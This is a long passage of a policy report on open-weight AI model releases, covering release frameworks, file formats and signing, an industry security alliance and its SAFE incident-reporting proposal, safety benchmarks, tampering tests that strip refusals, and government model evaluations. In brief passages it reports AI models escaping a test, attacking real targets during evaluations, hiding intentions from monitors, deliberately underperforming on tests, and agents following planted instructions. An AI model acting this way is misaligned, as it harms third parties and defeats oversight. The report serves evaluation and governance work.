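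The framework gives no formula for this and calls for a holistic judgement. Two careful developers could therefore reach different answers about the same model. Tse and colleagues expect this because developers differ in how much risk they tolerate. The test of society's resilience is also hard to apply because resilience varies by country. A country with good cyber defences and strict checks on orders of synthetic DNA can absorb more risk than one without them, but people in both can download the model, so a cautious developer would have to judge by the less prepared country.

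The judgement places a model in one of three zones, which determines the release decision. A model is green, and the developer can publish its weights, only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone had removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm. For a yellow model, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers, approving each download, or offering the model through a service while deciding about the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a developer discovers only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework's only remedy is a response by hosting platforms and others.

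This rule is stricter than it may look. A model might refuse every dangerous biology request but give expert help once someone removes its refusals. Good refusals and close monitoring might make that model acceptable under a rule for closed models, but it cannot be green under this framework. That fits the experimental evidence that refusals are easy to remove. The yellow zone is less clear, because a staged release can end with publication of the weights, and staging by itself does not make the model safer once its refusals are removed. Staging helps if the developer learns something in the early stages that could change its decision, or if defenders use the time to prepare.

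The framework bases the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. This means less work for smaller developers, but it brings back the moving baseline, because an ability that called for an outside audit when it was new would qualify for lighter measures once closed models had improved, even though it would be no less dangerous. The fixed red lines limit this problem, and Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review whether small increases in risk have added up. However, a developer that tests lightly may not notice that its model has crossed a red line.

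Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai and the other five for Concordia AI. Z.ai's involvement makes the recommendations more likely to be practical, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because the framework cites Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good staging. The contributors also took suggestions from outside researchers, including Stephen Casper. The recommendations don't commit Z.ai or anyone else to follow them or to accept outside checks. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has separately called on developers and open-source communities to write shared rules. Z.ai's next major release will be an early test of whether the company applies the recommendations it helped write.

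The framework's most debatable choice is to leave out loss of control for lack of evidence that open release makes it worse. The framework commits to adding it if such evidence appears. The July break-in at Hugging Face is consistent with this choice, because the models that escaped were closed. But the framework's own reasoning suggests that open release could make loss of control worse. A developer can shut down a closed model that turns out to have hidden harmful tendencies, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open one. For this reason, Anthropic counts serious alignment problems among the risks that may be higher with open weights.

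The omission has a limited effect because the red lines taken from the earlier framework include some for loss of control, so a model that crossed one would still belong in the red zone. The newer framework also calls for developers to disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, in case the model hides a harmful intention behind acceptable answers. But it gives open models an extra margin of safety only for misuse. A developer could therefore apply the same loss-of-control threshold to open and closed models, even though it can correct a mistake only if the model is closed.

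## What standards bodies and open-source foundations have agreed

Standards bodies and open-source foundations mostly work on narrower questions than company pledges cover, such as what "open source" means for an AI model, how to store its weights, and how to check where a file came from. They have agreed on a lot, but very little of it concerns whether a developer should publish a model.

### Definitions of openness

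The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be allowed to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the code for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

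Critics of the last requirement, such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, wanted developers to publish the data itself, as they would publish source code. The Open Source Initiative replied that developers cannot lawfully share some data, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would exclude useful models. Meta considered the requirement too strict and continued to call Llama open source. The compromise affects safety research because outsiders can learn from a description which sources a developer used, but can't search the text for hazardous documents that a filter missed.

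Mozilla found in its survey that few models meet even the compromise definition. In its own review, the Open Source Initiative passed some research models, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo, and failed Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The definition does not stop anyone from releasing a model, and in one respect it works against restraint, because it requires that users be free to use the model for any purpose. A licence that forbids weapons research therefore does not meet it.

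The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (2024) sorts models into three classes by how much their developers release. The lowest class requires the weights and documents such as a model card and evaluation results. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data. Developers grade their own models. They have to publish evaluation results, but the framework sets no minimum score, so a model that gave expert help with weapons could still qualify for the highest class.

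### File formats, signatures and component lists

Many early models came as files made with pickle, a Python tool for saving data. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file, so an attacker could disguise a password-stealing program as a set of weights. Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format in 2022 to prevent this. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is plain numbers. The file contains no code to execute, so software that opens it copies the numbers into memory without running anything from the file.

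Most large open-weight releases on Hugging Face now use safetensors, partly because the files load quickly. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after widely used software for training models. The format's protection covers only the weights, and some models come with separate code that users must decide whether to trust. It also protects only the computer that opens the file, so a model that never refuses requests can still be distributed as safetensors.

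Signing addresses a different problem. Anyone can upload a copy of a model under its original name, as someone has done with Inkling. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project, released a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The tool lists the strings for all the files and signs the list with a private key that only the developer holds. A user who downloads the model computes the strings again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. A computer that hashes one gigabyte per second would take about 13 minutes to hash the 756 GB of GLM-5.3.

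A valid signature proves that the files came from whoever holds the key and haven't been changed since they were signed, but not that the model is safe or that anyone tested it. Someone who removes a model's refusals can still put a valid signature on the altered version under their own name. Signing only stops them from passing it off as the original developer's work. Nvidia signs models in its own catalogue, but signing is much less common than using safetensors, because an unsigned model runs just as well.

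Companies also use machine-readable lists of their software's components to quickly find which products contain a flawed one. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard for such lists, added fields for AI models and datasets in April 2024, including training data, known limitations and a safety-risk rating from low to serious. A company with complete lists could find every product it had built on a flawed model, which would help with the problem of businesses that never install a corrected version. But the risk rating is optional, and developers assign it themselves without a common test.

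### Shared safety tools

A guard model checks whether a user's request or another model's answer breaks a set of rules. Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma) and Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) have each published one with open weights. Their categories of forbidden material differ, so a company that swaps one guard model for another also changes what it blocks.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI and others. It provides free tools for finding, reviewing and reporting harmful material, and began with child safety. In October 2025 OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model that takes a company's rules as input along with the material it classifies, so the company can change its rules without retraining the model.

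These tools are close to best-shot goods, since one good guard model can serve everyone who wants it. They make it cheaper for a small company to run an open model responsibly, but anyone can leave them out.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The largest recent effort of this kind is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 founding members, including Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and Thinking Machines. The members cited that month's break-in at Hugging Face, when closed models refused to help with the investigation. Hugging Face used an open model instead, which Nvidia identifies as Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

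Like the signatories of the July letter, the founders argued that defenders need capable open models, and they opposed "blanket restrictions". The Hugging Face case shows that defenders benefit from having a capable open model at hand, but GLM-5.2 had already been public for weeks, so the case doesn't show that they need every new model released without delay.

Members contribute working tools. Microsoft supplied MDASH, which uses several AI agents to find software flaws and prove that attackers could exploit them. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is working on a system that lets agents prove their identity to other software. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Amazon later added Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what.

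Most of this concerns the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information and lets it act. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that security depends on this whole system, including permissions, records and ways to stop an agent. *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Needs One Open Home* (2026), by Alan Shimel, founder of the technology outlet Techstrong, gives some evidence that harnesses matter. When the security company CrowdStrike used comparable models to look for software flaws, nearly 80 per cent of the alarms were false with a generic harness and about 20 per cent with one designed for security work. But whoever runs an open-weight model also chooses its harness, so better harnesses help companies that want to control their agents but don't prevent an attacker from using one with no controls.

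Shimel welcomed the Alliance but pointed out that it had no public charter, independent board, technical committee or neutral owner. He worried that the Alliance would itself depend on a single company while warning others against relying on one. He proposed one umbrella foundation for the whole project, because splitting the work among several existing foundations would leave nobody responsible for making the parts work together.

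Nvidia handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after the launch. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) wondered why Nvidia hadn't done so from the start, and expected companies to contribute more readily to a project that Nvidia doesn't control. Having a neutral owner addresses part of Shimel's criticism, but it doesn't bring in the developers who matter most to a convention on open weights.

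The Alliance had more than 120 members by early August, but only three of the ten leading open-weight developers appear on Nvidia's expanded list: Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Mistral. Mistral was not a member at the launch but had joined by the time the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. The list does not include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, even though the founders' main example depends on Z.ai's model. Anthropic has also stayed out.

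Some of the absent companies cooperate on security elsewhere. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a project to find, fix and responsibly disclose flaws in important open-source software, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the participants. All three depend on that software, whatever they think about open weights. The Alliance combines technical work with a campaign against restrictions on open models, which may deter companies that sell closed ones. That wouldn't explain the absence of Meta, which had signed the open-weights letter only days earlier.

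### SAFE, a proposal for learning from incidents

On 4 August 2026, Alliance members published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. Companies usually investigate AI failures privately, so others can repeat their mistakes. The drafters modeled SAFE on a NASA system in which people in aviation report safety problems confidentially and analysts look for patterns.

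According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft would require members to report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without authorisation or breached confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses and any system that kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. Believing that the target was a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting. This rule covers the incidents that prompted the proposal, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and, SiliconANGLE reports, Anthropic's attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

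Members would then follow a timetable, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive set out between them.

| What the member does | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

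The member would also preserve evidence, including the prompts, the agent's actions, its permissions and a full timeline. An Nvidia executive compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can record everything an agent does. Reviewers would use the evidence to work out which control failed. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), they would also ask whether a supplier, such as a cloud company, had undermined a control that others relied on.

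SAFE would turn repeated failures into shared tests, detection rules and recommended settings. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones and automatically stopping an agent when it is unclear which targets are permitted. Governments could observe but would have no control.

Existing ways of reporting software flaws fit these failures poorly. The security specialist Jacob Krell explains in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that when a model uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no patch to issue. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes them now. SAFE lists the events it covers, which avoids the old dispute over what counts as an AI "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose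 AI* (2025) found that experts had reached no consensus on the definition by July 2025.

MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes another attempt at shared reporting besides SAFE, a system for people who find flaws in AI models. These people often don't know where to send a report, and a report to one developer doesn't reach the others. This matters for open-weight models because a flaw in one model can also be present in many derivatives from different publishers.

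SAFE copies aviation's confidentiality but not its safe harbour, which is another reason the aviation system works. American regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. Under SAFE, a company that reported an incident might give regulators or opponents in court material to use against it. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that the proposal had met very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. But Cybersecurity Dive doubts how widely companies will adopt it, because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, are outside the Alliance.

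The SAFE proposal covers both open and closed models, and it could partly replace the monitoring that open-weight developers give up on release. Developers could learn of faults from companies that use their models and correct them in the next version, although criminals who use the same models won't file reports. In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance website still presented SAFE as a request for comments, so its deadlines were only proposed. Even if members adopted them all, SAFE would apply only after an incident, as would the channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up.

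### Formal standards

National and international standards bodies work more slowly, but laws and contracts can refer to their documents. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for AI, assess its risks, check its own performance and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does this. Anthropic holds a certificate, as do the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The certificate covers an organisation's procedures, not the safety of a particular model. Since each organisation sets its own limits on acceptable risk, a certified developer can release any weights that pass its own process.

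European standards will have more legal weight. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing them to support the AI Act, and a company that follows the finished standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. The work has run late, and a draft on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025. The standards mainly concern high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models rely on the Code of Practice instead.

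NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, whose second draft appeared in January 2025, comes closest to addressing the release decision. This voluntary guidance advises developers to work out how people might misuse a planned model, measure that risk, and delay deployment until they can manage it. The second draft pays more attention to open models than the first and recommends judging them by the risk they add relative to a baseline (marginal risk), but it doesn't specify whether that baseline should be fixed or change over time.

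TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2025 version warns that defects in an open model spread to whatever people build from it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. The framework is guidance, but TC260's documents can gain force later. Officials used a 2024 TC260 document on the security of generative AI services to help decide which chatbots to register, and a national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. That standard covers services offered to the public, so it doesn't directly govern downloadable model weights. TC260 still matters for a convention on open weights because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have more reason to follow it than to follow any Western body.

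Organisations can struggle to choose among so many documents. The chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, complained that students who ask which AI security framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. SANS, NIST and others have formed a group, MOSAIC, to coordinate their guidance, and the Linux Foundation announced in November 2026, in *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources*, that OpenSSF had joined. MOSAIC's members share an interest in consistent advice, so agreement should be easier for them than for rivals deciding whether to delay a product.

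### Which agreements spread

The theory of conventions predicted that formats would spread and restraint would not. None of these agreements has stopped a release, which fits the prediction about restraint. The prediction about formats needs qualifying, because signatures and SPDX lists are also formats but have spread much less among AI models than safetensors. A developer loses almost no users by omitting a signature, unlike by choosing an unusual file format. Hosting platforms could change this by refusing unsigned files or marking them clearly. They could use the same method to make developers attach a test report, but would still have to decide whether a bad result mattered.

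Most of these groups never attempted restraint, so their record is weak evidence that it is impossible. The Open Source Initiative exists to protect users' freedom, and the Alliance's founders oppose broad restrictions on open models.

Many security researchers who find a software flaw voluntarily tell the maintainers first and give them time, often 90 days, to repair it before publishing the details. The delay is short and ends on a known date, the researcher still gets the credit, and the repair makes publication much less dangerous.

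Developers could treat a new hacking ability similarly, by giving defenders the model for a fixed period before publishing its weights. Defenders would use the time to find and fix the flaws the model can exploit. The comparison fails for models that help people make biological weapons, because human biology can't be patched like software, and the danger would be largely unchanged after the delay.

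## Common safety benchmarks and who runs them

Developers who want to agree on which models to hold back need a way to compare them. Safety benchmarks can help, but two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same items, graded the responses the same way and ran the models under the same conditions.

EvalEval, a research project that collects published benchmark results, found that 78 per cent of them lacked at least one detail of the test setup. The most commonly missing detail was the limit on answer length. That limit can change a safety score, because a model cut off after two sentences may never reach the harmful part of its answer.

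*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which anyone had used on the leading models by March 2024. With so many to choose from, a developer can report only the few on which its model does well. Kaiyom and colleagues therefore ran the same five benchmarks on 24 prominent models.

### How AILuminate grades a model

AILuminate is an attempt by much of the industry to agree on one safety test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs it. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the working group that built it included researchers from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven and experts from Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Three of these companies are leading open-weight developers, but insideHPC names no Chinese company.

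The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, which are physical (such as violent crime), non-physical (such as defamation), or dependent on context (such as specialist advice). Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. A group of AI models trained as graders then classifies each response as following or breaking the rules.

Most of the grades are relative to a reference. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines this reference as a composite of the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table shows what each grade would require if the reference gave harmful responses to 2 per cent of prompts.

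| Grade | Harmful responses compared with the reference | If the reference's rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | Above 3% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many | Below 1% |
| Excellent | A fixed limit, whatever the reference does | Below 0.1% |

If MLCommons later adopted a safer reference with a rate of 1 per cent, a model with a rate of 2 per cent would fall from Good to Fair even though the model itself had not changed. The moving baseline would make this test stricter over time if small open models keep improving, whereas it makes marginal-risk tests more lenient.

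No system has earned Excellent, which may be partly because of grader error. The grade requires fewer than 12 harmful responses to 12,000 prompts. If the graders wrongly flagged one safe response in 500, they would flag about 24 from a perfectly safe model, and it would miss the grade. The scale counts only harmful responses, so a model that refused every request would do very well.

Each test consists of one prompt and one response, so it doesn't cover harm that develops over a long conversation. It also doesn't cover the hazards that worry governments most, such as an automated attack on a company's network, because these take many steps. A good grade is therefore mainly evidence that a chatbot behaves acceptably with ordinary users.

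MLCommons has also drafted a harder version, AILuminate Jailbreak, which uses prompts written to get around a model's refusals (jailbreaks). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good on the ordinary test, but MLCommons found that all 39 models it tested did worse on the jailbreak prompts. The draft focuses on open-weight models, but MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* withholds their names. Withholding them is fair to developers while the graders remain unreliable, and MLCommons itself warns that the graders' error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions. But without the names, buyers can't avoid a weak model and rivals can't criticize its developer. MLCommons planned a finished version for early 2026 but still listed only the draft in mid-2026.

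Two companies have since published rankings that name the models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with the company's own jailbreak test. It gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, so a model gains nothing by refusing everything. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on 78 models. It puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both closed models.

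Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst on Gray Swan's tests. If Gray Swan tested closed models as customers use them, part of the difference may come from filters that their developers add. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in showing that AI models need testing.

### Testing the model after someone has altered it

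All these benchmarks test a model as its developer released it, and most measure refusals, which are the easiest part of an open-weight model's safety to remove. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) conclude that tests using prompts alone cannot assess the realistic risks of open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that there is no mechanism for testing derivative models before people use them.

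Some developers have begun to test altered versions themselves. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the procedure for Apertus, a fully open Swiss model. The Apertus team removes the refusals from a copy of each release candidate, tests the copy, and gives outside evaluators access to it. Staff also examine every candidate by hand and can block the release. The team keeps the criteria for this examination private because they could help malicious users, so outsiders cannot compare the results with another developer's.

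Shared toolkits are meant to solve that problem. Dombrowski and colleagues published one that scores a model before and after its safeguards are removed. Developers of earlier defences had each chosen their own attacks and measures, so Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built another toolkit, *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. For each combination of method and model, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, ignoring any that cut the model's general knowledge score by more than 10 per cent. Without that limit, the most harmful result might come from a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to give useful help.

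On a scale of harmful responses from 0 to 1, every model, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering. Trying many attack settings answers one of the main criticisms of earlier tests, that a defence could look strong because the testers had attacked it badly.

The toolkits still don't give developers a common scale. TamperBench reports the worst result from many attacks, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply hazardous knowledge by willingness to answer, and TamperTest averages safety over one attack. The TAR defence scored very well for safety on TamperTest, but on TamperBench a TAR model was among the 21 that became harmful while keeping most of their general ability. The two groups may have used different versions of the defence, but a developer could still choose the more flattering test and report its result truthfully.

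Casper and colleagues add that testers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as training steps, tokens or computing power, and that no toolkit covers every known kind of tampering. They worry that without a common test, developers will be tempted to add superficial safeguards that defeat whichever attacks the testers use.

The shared tools also handle the largest models least well, although tampering evaluations matter most for those models. The largest model in the TamperBench experiments had 70 billion parameters. The toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues, as published in 2025, could not spread the work of removing safeguards over several machines, and one eight-chip machine could handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 and Inkling are more than twice that size.

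### How much testing to ask for

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that testing practices designed for closed models overlook risk factors specific to open-weight models. They propose that evaluation be proportional to those risks. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four approaches they checked for, and most met none. Some developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but few can be following a common practice.

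A convention's demands should also be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) weighs the information an evaluation provides against its burden on the developer. By that standard, some tampering tests are poor value. The full TamperBench procedure takes 360 runs per model (nine attacks with 40 settings each), which would cost $180,000 at $500 per run, the generous estimate given earlier for fine-tuning a model of Inkling's size. If the purpose is to find out whether refusals survive, the developer already knows they probably won't, since they failed in all 21 models.

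The developer would learn more by removing the refusals once, competently, and then testing what the model can do. At AISI's prices for GLM-5.2, ten attempts at a simulated network attack would cost about $460. The full set of attacks is worth paying for when a developer claims to have built a lasting safeguard, because the result is then uncertain.

A convention would also have to specify which models need these tests. Tse and colleagues propose setting the amount of testing by comparing a release with the best closed models, though they acknowledge that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available. A common benchmark of dangerous abilities would make this easier. Every developer would run the same short test, and only those whose models scored above a fixed level would run the expensive ones.

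### Governments that test other countries' models

Anyone can test published weights without asking the developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, has done this with several Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that the models read while working as agents. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the American models.

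The jailbreak result is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse than it seems, because a determined attacker can also remove the refusals from an American open-weight model. The result on planted instructions matters more to an honest business, because instructions in a stranger's email could make its agent act against the business.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department oversees CAISI, called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A Chinese developer could reasonably object that a rival government had chosen the tests. One test measured how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and CAISI reported no matching test for misleading American narratives.

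CAISI's later work partly answers this objection. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them by their results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek selected, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

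Independent estimates fall on both sides. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's figure is therefore plausible for a set that includes private tests. The choice of tests seems to explain more of the disagreement than the tester's nationality does. However, outsiders can't rerun the private tests.

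A joint test is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda. In July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a benchmark based on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

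The timing of that test is an argument for staged release. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have changed its plans. They had time for only a preliminary assessment, and Moonshot's hosting of the model restricted which tests they could run. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls for the US government to include open models in its voluntary review, which could give testers more time.

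Britain and the United States also belong to an international network of government AI institutes, which used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B for its first joint trial in November 2024. Open-weight models suit these trials because each institute can run identical files on its own computers. Britain and the United States are allies with some shared interests, so the best answer to a Chinese developer's objection would be for a Chinese institute to run the same benchmarks on the same files.

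### Gaming, language and cost

A developer can raise its score without making its model safer by training on the benchmark's questions. This could explain the longer lag on private benchmarks, although those benchmarks may also contain different kinds of tasks. The usual remedy is to hide the questions, as MLCommons, Gray Swan and CAISI all do. This is easier with an open-weight model because the tester can run it without the developer's involvement. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers it controlled, whereas testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers.

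A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues looked for this with a statistical method from school examinations. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of answers, so a student who misses easy questions but gets hard ones right looks suspicious. It detected simple forms of deliberate underperformance in AI models, but it might miss a model that hid its abilities more carefully.

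Almost every common benchmark has poor language coverage. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for agreement with Chinese government talking points, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, so an English test alone would have missed most of the effect. AILuminate has public results in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi versions in development, and its jailbreak draft covers only English. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that benchmarks are also scarce for other languages and for models that handle images or sound. Chinese developers have little reason to adopt a benchmark that doesn't cover the language many of their users speak.

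François and colleagues argue that the lack of standards already wastes developers' time on overlapping tools that don't work together. Small developers may fear the added cost of a common benchmark, but much shorter tests can reduce it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several of the benchmarks. This cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99 per cent. The questions have to come from a large hidden pool, because a developer could easily train a model on a fixed set of ten.

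Using fewer prompts reduces the work of questioning a model, but not the work of removing its safeguards first. It could help most with derivatives, which have usually been altered before they are uploaded. A hosting platform could run ten prompts on every upload, but not 12,000.

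## What developers disclose when they release weights

Test results help outsiders only if developers publish them in enough detail to interpret. Most developers publish them in a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Google developed the format in 2019 and that Hugging Face later adopted it as a text file with a machine-readable header. Many developers also publish a longer technical report.

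### Reporting on the most-downloaded models of 2025

Casper and colleagues audited what developers report about safeguards that matter specifically for open weights. They used Hugging Face figures from 15 October 2025 to identify the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released a general-purpose language model that year, then picked the most-downloaded model from each.

They then searched the cards and technical reports for five kinds of safeguard: safety-minded curation of training data (including data filtering), tamper-resistant training, tampering evaluations, staged release, and provenance methods, which help trace where a model has spread and what it came from. For each, they recorded whether the developer had written nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

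| Model | Developer | Data curation for safety | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
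| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten developers mentioned data curation and one reported a tampering evaluation. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance, so 43 of the 50 entries are "no mention".

The audit also covered image and video models that two earlier studies had linked to deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or footage of real people. The paper's table lists six of these models, but its text omits Stable Video Diffusion. Only the developers of FLUX and Wan2.x reported anything, each giving one to three sentences on data curation. The six models have the clearest record of misuse, though the report on the oldest, Stable Diffusion, dates from 2021, when few of these safeguards existed.

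Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and that their table does not rate the quality of safeguards. It measures how much a developer wrote, so a page describing an ineffective filter would rank above one sentence describing a thorough one. Some data curation entries concern material used after pretraining, whereas the best evidence for durable protection comes from filtering the pretraining data itself. The audit excluded guard models such as Qwen3Guard because users can switch them off.

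They suggest three possible reasons for the gaps: developers don't use these safeguards, use them without reporting it, or lack methods that work. The last reason fits tamper-resistant training, which has done badly in outside tests. It is less convincing for tampering evaluations and staged release, which need no scientific breakthrough. A developer that had delayed a release so outsiders could test the model would have little reason to keep quiet about it, so in most cases developers that don't report a staged release probably didn't do one. An unreported tampering evaluation is harder to interpret, because a developer might have run one and disliked the result.

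### How open-weight developers compare with closed ones

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score companies on 100 indicators, which range from how a company acquired its training data to how it monitors a model after release. The latest edition, from December, covers 13 companies. Seven submitted reports about their leading models. The researchers compiled the reports for the other six, using an AI agent to look for information they had missed.

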